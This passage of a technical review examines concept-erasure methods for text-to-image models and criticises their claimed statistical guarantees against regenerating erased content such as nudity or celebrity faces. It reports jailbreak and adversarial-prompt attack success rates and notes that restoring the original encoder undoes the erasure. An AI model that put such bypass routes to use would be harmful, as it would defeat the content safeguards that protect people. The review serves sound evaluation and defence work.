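The paper also tests reworded requests intended to get around the erasure. These succeeded 2.3% of the time against SCORE, 18.5% against ANT and 25.7% against MACE. The paper calls the test set "Universal Jailbreak Prompts" but doesn't cite a source for it or state how many prompts it contains, so others can't repeat the comparison. Neither FADE nor SCORE searches for adversarial prompts during training, although FADE's training prompts include synonyms and varied contexts.

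### Does the discriminator make the difference?

Both papers test their methods with one component removed at a time. In FADE, Fu and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with the squared difference between the internal features of concept images and neutral images. The detection rate rose from 0.0% to 7.8% for objects and from 0.4% to 12.5% for celebrities. Airplanes were often blurred but still present.

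Removing the preservation loss left the object rate at 0.0% but made the images worse. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set (lower is better), rose from 13.5 to 20.3, and some faces were distorted or blank. This fits the theory, because the removal loss favors images that are hard to tell apart and does not penalize poor image quality.

SCORE's version of the test can't have worked as described. Fu and colleagues report that the object rate rose from 0.4% to 8.1% without the adversarial loss. But the only other term in SCORE's objective is the preservation loss, which is already zero when training starts from the original weights. Training on that alone would change nothing, so the model would still generate the objects nearly every time. Fu and colleagues must have used a substitute loss that they don't mention.

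The FADE comparison is therefore the better evidence that a discriminator helps, but it shows an advantage over only one simple alternative. MACE and ANT, which have no discriminator, also did better than that alternative on both objects and celebrities.

### How far to trust the evidence

Five of SCORE's eight authors also worked on FADE, so the two papers are not independent confirmations of each other. Carter (2025), one of SCORE's authors, had already made a similar claim alone in *TRACE*, which presents another erasure method and formal conditions for provably suppressing a concept.

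SCORE doesn't cite FADE or compare itself with it, even though FADE reports a lower object rate. But SCORE's appendix repeats passages from FADE's appendix, including results still labeled FADE. SCORE's main text reports training for 8,000 steps on eight GPUs, while its appendix reports 1,000 steps on one. FADE has a similar discrepancy. Its main text reports a combined score of 82 for erasing 100 concepts at once, while its appendix attributes a score of 82.3 to erasing ten. Both appendices cite dozens of works on unrelated subjects, such as time-series forecasting and public opinion on e-cigarettes.

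Errors like these make outside checks more important, though they don't prove that the experiments are wrong. Both papers are preprints, and as of October 2026 neither method appears to have public code, a peer-reviewed version or an independent replication. DoCo is the easier adversarial method to examine because it has code and a peer-reviewed publication, but it has no bound.

The most serious omission is information needed to calculate the bound for a particular concept. The calculation requires the discriminator's final accuracy and the rate at which neutral prompts produce the concept. The FADE paper reports that training drove the accuracy "to near 50%" but has no table of final accuracies, and it assumes that the neutral rate is essentially zero. SCORE reports no accuracies. "Near 50%" is too vague to guarantee a rate as low as the 0.4% that FADE measured. Even if neutral prompts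 never produced a celebrity's face and the discriminator were the best possible, an accuracy of 51% would guarantee only that the face appears in at most 2% of images. Guaranteeing 0.4% would require an accuracy of no more than 50.2%.

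## Does a discriminator at chance prove that the concept is gone?

Fu and colleagues stop training FADE once its discriminator performs at chance, and they calculate TV from that discriminator's accuracy. But the formula they use holds only for the best possible classifier. Any other classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, and the guarantee requires an upper bound.

### The direction of the inequality

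No classifier can beat the Bayes-optimal accuracy, which equals (1 + TV)/2. So for any classifier J, with both kinds of prompt equally likely,

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy(J) − 1

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) includes a short proof that a discriminator's accuracy gives a lower bound on TV. If a discriminator is right 80% of the time, TV is at least 0.6. If it is right 55% of the time, TV is at least 0.1 but could be as high as 1. At 50%, the inequality gives only TV ≥ 0, which is always true.

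High accuracy can therefore prove that the two kinds of image differ, but chance accuracy can prove that they are alike only if the discriminator is known to be close to optimal. The FADE paper acknowledges that no real discriminator has infinite capacity and assumes that a "sufficiently expressive" one comes close enough, but it gives no way to check this for a particular network. If the discriminator's accuracy is 20 percentage points below the optimum, the TV calculated from it is too low by 0.4.

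Researchers in fair machine learning had already encountered this problem. They use the same formula to bound how differently a decision rule can treat two groups of people. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) point out that several earlier papers derived a valid bound from the optimal classifier, then replaced it with a small trained network. Nobody knew how far the network was from the optimum, so those papers could not offer a usable certificate.

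### A discriminator that can't see dogs

Suppose an edited model draws a dog in 30% of its images from concept prompts and in none from neutral prompts. A discriminator that attributes images with a dog to concept prompts and all others to neutral prompts would be right 65% of the time, so TV is at least 0.3.

Now suppose the discriminator measures only the average brightness of an image, and brightness has the same distribution after both kinds of prompt. Its accuracy is then 50%, and the formula gives a TV of 0. Since neutral prompts never produce a dog, we would certify that the probability of a dog is zero when it is actually 30%.

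A discriminator can also score 50% even though its output separates the images. For example, it might give every dog image a score of 0.4 and every other image 0.3. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it labels everything "neutral" and is right half the time. With a cutoff of 0.35, it is right 65% of the time. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) warns that a cutoff of one half, which is correct for the optimal classifier, can be a very poor choice for a trained one.

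### Four reasons for chance accuracy

The brightness discriminator fails because it lacks capacity, meaning that no setting of its weights would let it recognise a dog. A larger network might fail because of optimisation, if suitable weights exist but training never finds them. It might also fail because the developer supplied too few images, so that it learns accidental features of those images and does no better than guessing on new ones.

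Adversarial erasure adds a fourth cause, because the image model trains against this particular discriminator. If the discriminator recognises dogs mainly by their ears, the model can lower its loss by generating dogs with odd ears. The discriminator should then learn to use other features, but it may lag behind, or the two networks may cycle without converging. A different discriminator, trained from scratch on the finished model, might detect the dogs immediately.

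A larger discriminator helps when capacity is too low, more images help when the sample is too small, and training a new discriminator from scratch helps when the model has adapted to the old one. An accuracy of 50% is consistent with all four failures and with successful erasure.

### How much a bounded discriminator can miss

The best-developed theory of this problem concerns GANs. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) examines what follows when the discriminator can do no better than guess. It shows that a discriminator with p adjustable weights can't reliably distinguish a rich distribution from one that contains only about p/ε² different images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the largest difference between the discriminator's average outputs on the two distributions.

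Suppose a model produces new images for neutral prompts, but for concept prompts it draws from a fixed store of images sampled earlier from the same distribution. The probability that an image is in the store is 1 after a concept prompt and almost 0 after a neutral one, so TV is close to 1. But for a discriminator with a million weights and ε = 0.1, a store of roughly 100 million images is enough to limit its accuracy to about 55%, the same figure from which Fu and colleagues infer a TV of at most 0.1. Arora and colleagues add that giving the discriminator more samples doesn't help, because its capacity is the limit.

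Extending the example shows that even unlimited capacity would not be enough. Suppose the store holds a trillion images and a tester draws 10,000 of them. The chance that any image appears twice is about one in 20,000. Without a repeat, the sample looks just like 10,000 new images, so no analysis of it can reveal the store. A procedure that certified a low TV for a perfectly erased model would almost always certify a low TV for this model too, even though its TV is close to 1. Preventing this false certification requires some knowledge of the model beyond the sampled images.

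A larger discriminator does not always help either, even when samples are plentiful. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the output of some fairly small generators is far from the target distribution, yet no discriminator in a broad class of networks of practical size can detect the difference. The assumption is that certain simple functions can produce output that no efficient test can distinguish from random.

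*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proves that even networks with a single neuron can, as a set, distinguish any two different distributions. But the difference they detect can be far smaller than TV. Only an exact zero across the whole set would prove that two distributions are identical, and a finite sample can't establish an exact zero. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a small distance can mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

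These results show that chance accuracy does not in general imply a low TV. They are weaker evidence that a real erased model produces dogs that its discriminator fails to detect. In the store example, dogs are about equally common after both kinds of prompt, and Chen and colleagues designed their generators to produce this kind of failure. A dog is much easier to detect than whether an image belongs to a store, and image classifiers of ordinary size recognise dogs well. Experiments are needed to show whether discriminators miss such visible features in practice.

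### What fresh classifiers recovered from text

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) trained a network to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Meanwhile, an adversary tried to recover the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age from the network's internal representation of the tweet, and the network trained to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which seemed to show that the attribute had been removed.

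Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, called an attacker, on its representations. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the attacker's was 56.0%. The two had the same architecture and used the same data, so limited capacity or a shortage of examples can't explain the difference. More likely, the adversary had not kept up with the network during training, or the network had adapted to the adversary. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in all four experiments, where chance is 50%.

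| Main task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. In the second row, the attacker's accuracy was 9.2 points higher than the adversary's. Someone who mistook the adversary's accuracy for an upper limit would conclude that TV is at most about 0.08, but the attacker's accuracy implies that it is at least 0.26.

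Elazar and Goldberg also tried to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave its loss more weight and trained several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8% on sentiment and race, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task. Some settings reduced leakage of one attribute but increased leakage of another, and none removed the information completely.

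*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, qualified part of this result. It repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on new data. On held-out tweets from the same collection, written by people who did not appear in the training data, the attackers reached 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On most other collections they were close to chance. The same was true of attackers for the network trained without an adversary, so much of what they had learned was specific to one collection of tweets by 436 people.

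Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original study had found the largest leak. In that study, the attacker on sentiment and race did slightly better, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. Barrett and colleagues also say that their findings do not change the main point, that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute.

For concept erasure, the two studies together suggest training a new discriminator after the edit and testing it on new images. This is easier than with tweets, because the edited model can generate as many images as needed. The evidence comes from small text networks, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a diffusion model. The detection rates in the FADE paper don't show this either, because they come from ready-made concept detectors, each of which can miss odd-looking examples.

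### SCORE's attempt to close the gap

The SCORE paper acknowledges that real discriminators have limited capacity and offers several theorems to deal with it. The important one is Theorem 4.10, because it tries to connect the trained discriminator with the optimal one. Let ê be the trained discriminator's error rate on n sample images and e* the error rate of the best possible classifier. Fu and colleagues claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

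|e* − ê| ≤ O( √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) )

where d is the VC dimension of the discriminator's class, a measure of how many different ways of labelling images the class can represent. They conclude that if ê is about 0.5, then e* is too.

Standard VC theory doesn't support this. It shows that with enough samples, every classifier in the class has a measured error close to its true error. The classifier with the lowest measured error is then close to the best in its class. It doesn't compare the class with classifiers outside it. The shortfall of a trained discriminator D has two parts:

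error(D) − e* = [error(D) − best error in the class] + [best error in the class − e*]

More data can shrink the first bracket, provided training finds a good classifier, but it has no effect on the second. The brightness discriminator is a counterexample to the theorem. Every classifier in its class has an error of 0.5, while e* is at most 0.35 because of the dogs. The gap therefore stays at 0.15 or more however large n becomes, but under the theorem, it should vanish.

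Theorem 4.16 builds on the same mistake. Fu and colleagues claim that about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² training samples guarantee a TV of at most ε. But the number of samples affects how precisely a tester can measure a discriminator's error, while the model's TV depends on how training changed it. For example, an unedited model will keep generating dogs no matter how many samples are drawn from it.

The required number of images would also be very large. If d were 10 million, which is plausible for a large image network when all its weights are trained, an ε of 0.1 would require about a billion images, ignoring constant factors. SCORE trains for 8,000 steps, so it would have to generate about 125,000 images per step.

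Fu and colleagues also try to limit the mutual information between the kind of prompt and the image. In Theorem 4.17 they claim that

I(C;X) ≤ min over models of max over discriminators of L_adv

The removal loss, which is part of L_adv, grows without limit as a discriminator's scores for concept images approach 1. If any discriminator is allowed, the right-hand side is infinite, so the statement is true but doesn't constrain the left-hand side.

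The proof sketch suggests that Fu and colleagues had the discriminator's ordinary cross-entropy in mind, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. That quantity is at least as large as the uncertainty about C that remains after seeing the image. It is therefore an upper limit on the uncertainty and gives a lower limit on the information:

I(C;X) ≥ log 2 − cross-entropy(D)

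The brightness discriminator can only output 0.5, so its cross-entropy is one bit, which shows only that the information is at least zero. The dogs alone carry about 0.17 bits. Theorem 4.17 reverses the inequality by treating this lower bound on the information as an upper bound. Inferring a low TV from chance accuracy makes the same error, because accuracy also gives only a lower bound on TV.

The proof of Theorem 4.2, which gives the faulty limit log(1/(1 − 2e*)), drops a term as well as using Fano's inequality in reverse. Even if the reversed inequality were correct, the remaining steps would give log(2/(1 − 2e*)). That limit would rule nothing out, because it is never less than log 2, the most information an image could carry about a coin toss.

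Lemma 4.15 correctly bounds the mutual information by ε log(2/ε) when the total variation distance (TV) is at most ε. Its proof cites Pinsker's inequality, which bounds TV in terms of KL divergence rather than the reverse, but the lemma still follows from a tighter bound of ε bits. For ε = 0.1, the lemma's bound is 0.43 bits and the tighter bound is 0.1 bits. Both bounds require a proof that TV is at most ε, and none of the other theorems provides one for a trained discriminator.

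### A test that a model can fail

A discriminator's accuracy still gives a lower limit on TV. After the edit, a tester can freeze the model, generate new images and train several discriminators of different designs, preferably larger than the one used for erasure. Suppose the best of them classifies 10,000 further images with 60% accuracy. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy is above 59%, so TV is at least 0.18. That would refute a developer's claim that TV is at most 0.1.

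The tester has to choose the discriminator and its cutoff on one set of images and measure its accuracy on another. Otherwise, the best of 20 useless discriminators would probably score slightly above chance by luck.

Failing this test shows that the images are distinguishable, but the difference could be dogs or something harmless, such as a change in background. A method from Elazar and Goldberg could help to tell which. They trained ten attackers and read the tweets that at least nine classified correctly. A tester could look at the corresponding images and see whether they show the concept. If no discriminator can tell the images apart, that is some reassurance, but it doesn't give a number for the guarantee.

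### A claim about a fixed set of classifiers

A tester can get an upper limit by restricting the claim to a bounded class of discriminators. Arora and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the largest difference any discriminator in the class can find between the samples is close to the largest difference any of them could find between the full distributions. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to p/ε², where p is the number of discriminator parameters and ε is the allowed error. If the tester could show that no discriminator in the class separates the sampled images, the result would hold for new images too.

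Searching the whole class of neural networks is difficult because training finds one set of weights, with no assurance that another wouldn't do better. A tester can avoid this problem by using a finite list of classifiers. Suppose the tester fixes 1,000 classifiers in advance and runs them all on 100,000 independent images, with a fair coin choosing the kind of prompt for each image. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the tester can be 95% confident that no classifier's true accuracy exceeds its measured accuracy by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If none measures above 51%, any classifier's rate of answering "concept" can differ between the two kinds of prompt by at most 3.4 points.

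This guarantee covers dogs if the list includes a good dog detector. It doesn't cover half-erased dogs that every classifier on the list misses, and covering those was the main reason to use TV. The guarantee bounds a form of H-divergence, which measures only the differences that a chosen class of classifiers can detect.

### Certificates when the outputs are restricted

FARE shows how to get an upper limit on the unfairness of every possible classifier. Jovanović and colleagues wanted to publish records about people in a form that would prevent anyone from building a decision rule that treats two groups very differently. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, which is the gap P1(E) − P0(E). Their encoder, a decision tree, replaces each person's record with one of k fixed representations, or cells. Everyone in a cell looks identical, so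 a classifier can only choose one answer per cell.

The optimal adversary therefore predicts, for each cell, the group that is more likely to land there. Its accuracy depends on a limited set of proportions, which Jovanović and colleagues estimate from data. They put confidence limits on the overall share of each group and on the mix of groups in every cell, then allow for sampling error in how often each cell occurs. These give an upper limit S on the optimal accuracy, and 2S − 1 is the certificate. It holds with 95% confidence for any classifier, including one designed to discriminate.

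In one test on health records, a small neural network trained on the representations had a measured gap of 26.2%, and the certificate was 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first network, but all stayed below 39.1%. The certificates can be much looser. When they applied representations to five new prediction tasks and kept the measured gap to 5% or less, the certificates ranged from 12% to 57%. More data tightens the certificates, while more cells tend to loosen them.

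An image model doesn't choose its output from a short list of cells. A tester could sort its images into 100 categories and apply FARE's calculation, but the certificate would cover only properties that depend on the category. A certificate that covered everything in the image would require the model to return one of a limited number of stock pictures. Restricting the text representation that guides the model may be more practical, because anything the image reveals about the prompt has to pass through that representation.

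## Can the guarantee be given for the text representation instead?

The image generator in a text-to-image model receives only the vectors that the text encoder makes from the prompt. If the encoder gave "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of an object" the same vectors, both prompts would lead to the same distribution of images with any generator. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, use this idea in an erasure method called Text Encoder Alignment, which trains only the text encoder and leaves the denoising network and decoder frozen. They also prove a bound like the one from total variation distance, but they measure the distance between text representations instead of images.

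Working on the text representation avoids the main practical difficulty of FADE and SCORE, which is passing the training signal back through dozens of denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA takes about five seconds on one GPU.

### A bound measured on text vectors

Write z for all the vectors that the encoder makes from one prompt, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Let D1 be the distribution of z for randomly drawn concept prompts, and D0 the distribution for neutral prompts. H-divergence comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another. It compares the two distributions using a chosen class H of yes-or-no classifiers:

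d_H = 2 × max over classifiers η in H of |D1(η = 1) − D0(η = 1)|

d_H ranges from 0 to 2. If H contains every possible classifier, half of d_H is the total variation distance between D1 and D0. A smaller class can miss differences between them, so half of d_H is at most the total variation distance.

Now let h(z) be the probability that the frozen generator draws the concept when it receives z, averaged over the starting noise. Training doesn't touch the generator, so h is a fixed function. The average of h over D1 is the generation probability for concept prompts, which Farashah and colleagues call the concept risk, R1. The average over D0 is the risk for neutral prompts, R0. Their Proposition 1 is

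R1 ≤ R0 + ½ d_H

provided that H contains the classifier "h(z) > t" for every threshold t from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

The proof rests on a way of rewriting averages. A probability such as 0.3 exceeds every threshold between 0 and 0.3 and none above, so the total length of the thresholds it exceeds is 0.3. The same holds for every value of h, and averaging over z gives

R1 = ∫ D1(h(z) > t) dt and R0 = ∫ D0(h(z) > t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

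At each t, the two integrands are the rates at which the classifier "h(z) > t" outputs yes under the two distributions. This classifier belongs to H, so the rates differ by at most ½ d_H. The thresholds cover an interval of length 1, so the first integral exceeds the second by at most ½ d_H.

For example, suppose every neutral prompt has a 1% chance of producing a dog. Nine in ten concept prompts have the same 1% chance, and the rest have a 90% chance. Then R0 is 1% and R1 is 9.9%. A classifier with its threshold at 50% outputs yes for 10% of the concept prompts and none of the neutral ones. If no classifier in H does better, the bound is 11%.

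### Which classifiers must the class contain?

The guarantee depends on the condition about thresholds. To decide whether h(z) exceeds 50% for a single prompt, a tester would have to generate many images from that prompt and run a concept detector on each. A classifier that decided this from the text vectors alone would have to predict how the whole generator responds to them. Farashah and colleagues assume that H contains such classifiers but don't show that any practical class does.

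Letting H contain every classifier satisfies the condition, but it can make the bound trivial. The text encoder is deterministic and has no equivalent of the random noise that makes image distributions overlap, so a finite list of prompts gives a finite list of representations. Unless a concept prompt and a neutral prompt receive exactly the same vectors, a classifier that stores the list can always tell them apart. TV is then 1, and the bound guarantees only that a probability is at most 1. This happens even if the vectors differ only in the eighth decimal place and the images are indistinguishable.

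The smallest class that satisfies the condition contains only the thresholds of h. This class gives the tightest bound the proposition allows, but evaluating its classifiers means generating images from concept prompts and counting the ones that show the concept, which already gives an estimate of R1. To be useful, H would have to contain good approximations to the thresholds of h, be easy to search, and still be too limited to recognise individual prompts. I don't know of a method for showing that a given class meets all three requirements for a diffusion model.

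The appendix to the TEA paper also proves that, with an unlimited discriminator, training has an equilibrium in which the two distributions of representations are identical and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. The H-divergence is then zero for every class, and R1 equals R0. The proof assumes that the encoder can make the distributions identical while staying close to its original output on neutral prompts. Because the distributions are discrete, the encoder must map concept prompts to exactly the same vectors as neutral ones, in matching proportions. Like FADE's theorem, the proof doesn't show that training reaches this equilibrium.

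### How TEA trains the encoder

To erase nudity, Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 concept prompts and five neutral versions of each, which makes 250 pairs. One pair is "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small two-layer network, the discriminator, looks at one token's vector at a time and estimates the probability d that it came from a concept prompt. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the encoder, whose loss is

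L_enc = λ_adv L_adv + λ_pres L_pres

L_adv is the average of −log(1 − d) over the tokens of concept prompts. This is FADE's removal loss, applied to text vectors. L_pres is the average cosine distance between the new and original vectors for each token of a neutral prompt:

L_pres = average of (1 − cosine of the angle between new and original vector)

The two losses correspond to the two terms of the bound. The adversarial loss is meant to lower the H-divergence, and the preservation loss is meant to keep R0 low by holding the representations of neutral prompts in place. Neither correspondence is strict. For example, cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, so a small L_pres doesn't prove that the generator's output for a neutral prompt is unchanged.

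Both kinds of prompt pass through the current encoder at every step. Farashah and colleagues also tried keeping the neutral vectors at their original values, but the discriminator quickly became too accurate for the encoder to learn from it.

The discriminator examines every token because other words' vectors also carry information about the concept, as in the MACE experiment with "puppy". When Farashah and colleagues trained only on the tokens that name the concept, the average success rate of attacks rose from 1.14% to 11.76%. They explain that the generator can still use information from any position left out of training. However, their loss leaves out the padding that fills up a short prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 normally passes those positions to the denoising network too.

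A discriminator that examines one token at a time can also miss information available to a generator that receives them all. Suppose two positions each carry either a 0 or a 1, with equal probability. After neutral prompts they always match, and after concept prompts they always differ. Neither position alone gives any information about the kind of prompt, so even the best token-level discriminator does no better than chance. But a generator that compares the two positions could draw a dog exactly when they differ. The encoder could therefore, in principle, pass a perfect token-level test while R1 was 100%.

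### What the measured proxy shows

To check whether training had lowered the H-divergence, Farashah and colleagues used a standard estimate called the Proxy A-Distance (PAD):

PAD = 2 × (1 − 2 × test error)

For each layer of the encoder, they averaged each prompt's token vectors and trained a linear classifier to separate concept prompts from neutral ones. They repeated this over ten random train-test splits. PAD is 0 when the classifier is right half the time and 2 when it is always right.

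A PAD of 0.4 corresponds to a test error of 40%. If this class of classifiers met the condition, the H-divergence would add half the PAD, 0.2, to the bound. With R0 at 1%, the concept would then appear after at most 21% of concept prompts. The TV formula gives the same bound for an accuracy of 60%.

But linear classifiers on averaged vectors don't meet the condition. The generator's cross-attention layers let a region of the image respond strongly to one token, while averaging over a 20-token prompt shrinks a change in that token's vector to a twentieth of its size. A linear classifier also can't detect a concept that appears when some feature is far from zero in either direction, but a generator can respond to both directions. The trained classifier may not be the best in its class, so a low PAD has the same weakness as a discriminator at chance.

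Farashah and colleagues plot PAD between concept and neutral prompts but don't report the values. In the original encoder, the two kinds of prompt were separable at every layer. TEA lowered PAD at every transformer layer, and most strongly in the last ones, which matter most because the generator uses the encoder's output. DES, an earlier method that also trains the text encoder, reduced PAD less. This is good evidence that training moved the representations in the intended direction, but it doesn't give a number for the bound.

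They also measured PAD between concept prompts and captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. It stayed close to 2 after training, so even a linear classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly. They take this as a sign that TEA hasn't collapsed all prompts together, which seems right. But it also means the bound would rule out nothing if COCO captions were used as the neutral prompts.

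### Attack results and their cost

The experiments are more impressive than the theory. Farashah and colleagues ran three published sets of adversarial prompts (MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D) and used NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, to count successful attacks. The table gives the average over the three sets. A lower FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) is better, as is a higher CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions. Both scores use 5,000 ordinary COCO captions.

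| Model | Method | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unedited | 92.58% | – | 31.45 |
| | UCE | 43.36% | 11.75 | 31.28 |
| | ESD | 32.62% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| | DES | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| | TEA | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | Unedited | 42.79% | – | 32.25 |
| | DES | 24.86% | 8.87 | 32.12 |
| | TEA | 7.49% | 11.03 | 31.13 |

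On version 1.4, the difference between TEA and DES is too small to matter. On 3.5-large, TEA has a large advantage, but its FID is higher and its CLIP score is about one point lower. This tradeoff depends on how the two losses are weighted. When Farashah and colleagues raised the preservation weight from 0.5 to 2 on version 1.4, with λ_adv at 0.5, the CLIP score on a smaller test rose from 30.34 to 30.97, but the attack success rate also rose from 1.25% to 4.96%.

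TEA also works on other concepts. When it erased ten celebrities together, a face recogniser identified them in fewer than 1% of their images. The recogniser still identified 100 other celebrities in 82.6% of their images, compared with 89.8% before the edit. At least 96.8% of the images for erased celebrities contained a face, so missing faces don't explain the low recognition rate.

These attack rates were measured, not derived from Proposition 1. Nobody has both shown that a class of classifiers meets the proposition's condition and bounded the H-divergence for that class. Even if someone did, the proposition would not cover prompts drawn from a distribution other than the one used to define D1.

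An experiment with a third model, FLUX.1-dev, shows how much h depends on the generator and the detector. Farashah and colleagues put two encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX without further training. The average attack success rate fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. On Ring-A-Bell it was still 48.10%, but many of the detections they inspected were of clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LlavaGuard, a model trained to judge whether an image is unsafe, flagged only 16.46% of the same images. A class that was adequate for one combination of generator and detector might therefore not be adequate for another.

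TEA removes the route from a prompt to the concept, but the generator is frozen and can still draw it. The threat model in the TEA paper covers attackers who choose prompts, including those who can inspect the weights, but not attackers who change the weights. Someone with a copy of the model could put the original text encoder back.

### Equal averages

The text vectors can meet a weaker requirement exactly. In 2023, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues published *LEACE*, a formula for erasing a concept from a set of vectors so that no linear classifier can detect it better than a constant guess. The guarantee holds when the vectors from concept examples and neutral examples have the same average. LEACE makes the averages equal using the linear correction that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

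Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, so equal average vectors give equal average scores. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train logistic regression, replacing varied scores with their average never increases the average loss. A constant score therefore does at least as well as any linear one.

"Better than a constant guess" refers here to loss, not accuracy. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate that is always 0 for neutral prompts. For concept prompts, it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to correct, and logistic regression learns nothing. But a classifier that answers "concept" whenever the coordinate is below −0.5 is right 87.5% of the time. So LEACE's guarantee doesn't make the H-divergence zero, even for linear classifiers with a cutoff.

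A generator that drew a dog whenever the coordinate exceeded 2 would do so for a quarter of these concept prompts and for no neutral ones. To carry the guarantee over to images, we would have to assume that the concept's probability h is a linear function of the text vectors, plus a constant. Equal average vectors would then give equal concept probabilities. There is little reason to believe this assumption, because a diffusion model runs the vectors through many nonlinear layers at every step. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on language models, not diffusion models.

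### Exact replacement of one vector

UCE is meant to give a concept's vector the same keys and values as a substitute's while preserving other concepts, but its least-squares solution only balances these two goals. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an edit that achieves both exactly for a single concept.

Let W be one of the matrices that UCE edits, c the vector for "dog" and c* the vector for its substitute. (The first of the two projections in the title is an optional way of constructing c* from several safe concepts.) Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors covering every direction at right angles to the preserved concepts, and let x = Uᵀc be the part of "dog" that lies in those directions. The edit adds

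ΔW = W(c* − c) xᵀUᵀ / ‖x‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a preserved vector gives zero, because that vector has no component in U. Multiplying ΔW by c gives W(c* − c), so the edited matrix maps "dog" to the same output that the original matrix gave for its substitute. This only requires that x isn't zero, that is, that "dog" isn't a linear combination of the preserved vectors.

For any other vector p, the edit adds the same shift multiplied by xᵀUᵀp / ‖x‖². If this multiplier is 0.6 for "puppy", its output moves 60% as far as the output for "dog" did. No theorem establishes whether the generator still draws a dog from the shifted output. When several concepts are erased together, the replacement may not be exact, and the paper's theorem gives a minimum distance that each output moves. This is weak evidence of erasure, since an output can move a long way and still produce a dog.

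Zhang and colleagues state their goal as a limit δ on the probability of unwanted content in the images generated for every target prompt, but their theorems concern only vectors. Extending the theorems to images would require also assuming that the vector c accounts for all the information about the concept that the generator gets from a real prompt, and that the substitute doesn't produce the concept.

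The first assumption fails in Stable Diffusion, as the appendix to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* explains. The encoder adds a vector for each word's position and mixes information between words, so the vector that reaches W for "dog" in a sentence isn't c. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why erasure slightly damages other concepts despite a proof that it preserves them perfectly, but it also undermines the proof that the erased concept is replaced exactly. In their tests on version 1.4, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.8% of images on average, compared with 7.8% for UCE. After they erased Picasso's style, 26% of images still counted as Picassos.

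The first assumption can also fail when the edit targets the wrong vector. According to Zhang and colleagues, the official UCE code edits only the last token of a phrase. When they used it to erase "golf ball", it therefore replaced "ball" but not "golf", and the classifier still detected golf balls in 56% of the images.

In FLUX, they edit the embedding layer, where each token gets its first vector, before position and context are added. A real guarantee about images is possible here. If every text encoder in the model gave "church" exactly the same first vector as "temple", then "a photo of a church" and "a photo of a temple" would be the same input and produce the same distribution of images, so TV would be 0 for this pair of prompts. But the bound would still include the rate at which "temple" produces churches. With "temple" as the substitute, the classifier found a church in 12% of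 the images, perhaps because some temples look like churches. The guarantee also would not cover "chapel" or "cathedral".

### From a small distance to a small probability

These methods lack a link between how close two text vectors are and how similar their rates of producing the concept are. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume such a link directly in *Semantic Surgery*. Their method edits the text vectors of each incoming prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Let e be the prompt's representation and Δe the representation of "dog" minus that of an empty prompt. The method uses the angle between e and Δe to estimate how strongly the prompt expresses "dog", on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts that share of Δe from e.

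Xiong and colleagues compare the result e′ with an ideal representation, the one the encoder would give to the same prompt without the dog. Their bound is

probability of a dog given e′ ≤ λ(ξ + δ‖Δe‖)

Here ξ is the largest distance from the ideal that remains after subtracting the correct amount, and δ is the largest error allowed in the estimated amount. Together they limit how far e′ can be from the ideal. The Lipschitz constant λ is the most that the concept's probability can change per unit of distance, so multiplying the distance limit by λ gives a limit on the change in probability. The theorem adds a small term for prompts where the error exceeds δ.

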